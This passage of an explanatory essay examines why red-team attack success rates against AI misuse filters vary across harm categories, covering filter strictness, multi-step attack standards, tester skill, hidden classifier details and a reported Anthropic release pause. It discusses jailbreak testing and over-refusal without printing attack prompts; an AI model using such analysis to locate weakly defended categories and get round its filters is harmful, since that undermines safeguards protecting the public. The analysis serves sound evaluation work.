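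A clear definition probably helps too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of investment. The institute suggests that a harm with few legitimate uses is easier to block without losing useful answers. That also gives companies more reason to spend money on blocking it. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, since the two Fable models resisted cyber attacks well despite the overlap with legitimate work. But without a measure of false refusals, we can't tell whether they accurately distinguished harmful requests from legitimate ones or simply refused too many of both.

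Companies also choose how strict each filter is. A company may accept many false refusals to prevent a biological weapon but very few to prevent an insult. Attacks would then succeed less often against the weapons filter, even if the same method separated harmful from harmless requests equally well in both cases. A fair comparison would set both filters to block the same share of legitimate requests on closely related subjects.

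The standard for a successful attack can also make narrow harms look better protected, because they demand more from the attacker. Building a weapon takes many steps, so Anthropic's testers needed detailed answers to several questions. In a simple model based on their best tester, Anthropic's researchers assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If there are ten independent steps, the chance of getting every answer is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Someone who wants a single hateful post would succeed 60% of the time against an equally strong defense. The extra steps do reduce the danger, but they don't mean that the defense enforces its rules any better.

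Testers' skill matters most when they have to judge technical answers themselves. Anthropic told participants which answers had passed, so they didn't need to be weapons experts. The institute used experienced attackers, so lack of skill is a less likely explanation for the gap it found between biology and other harms. But testers may still know more tricks for common kinds of misuse than for subjects they seldom attack.

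### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders usually see the result of an attack but not which defense stopped it. A refusal may come from the model's training or from a classifier with its own threshold, and an update can change either one. Companies can see which filter acted and how often, but they can't directly count the successful attacks that no filter caught.

Some secrecy has a good reason. Anthropic leaves out certain details of its classifiers to protect them, the institute doesn't name the systems in its comparisons, and Maple and colleagues withhold their attack prompts so that developers can't train against the test. As a result, outsiders can't match a category's success rate to the money spent on it or the legitimate requests refused because of it.

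Anthropic's recent decisions suggest that the company isn't satisfied with its own misuse filters. In late November 2026, its chief executive announced a pause on the general release of new frontier models until those filters improve (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. The company has delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), and Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

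The pause is evidence that the existing filters aren't good enough for Anthropic's newest models, but it doesn't show which harms they fall short on. The filters may be no worse than before. A more capable model can do more damage each time an attack succeeds, so a success rate that was acceptable for an older model may be too high for its replacement.
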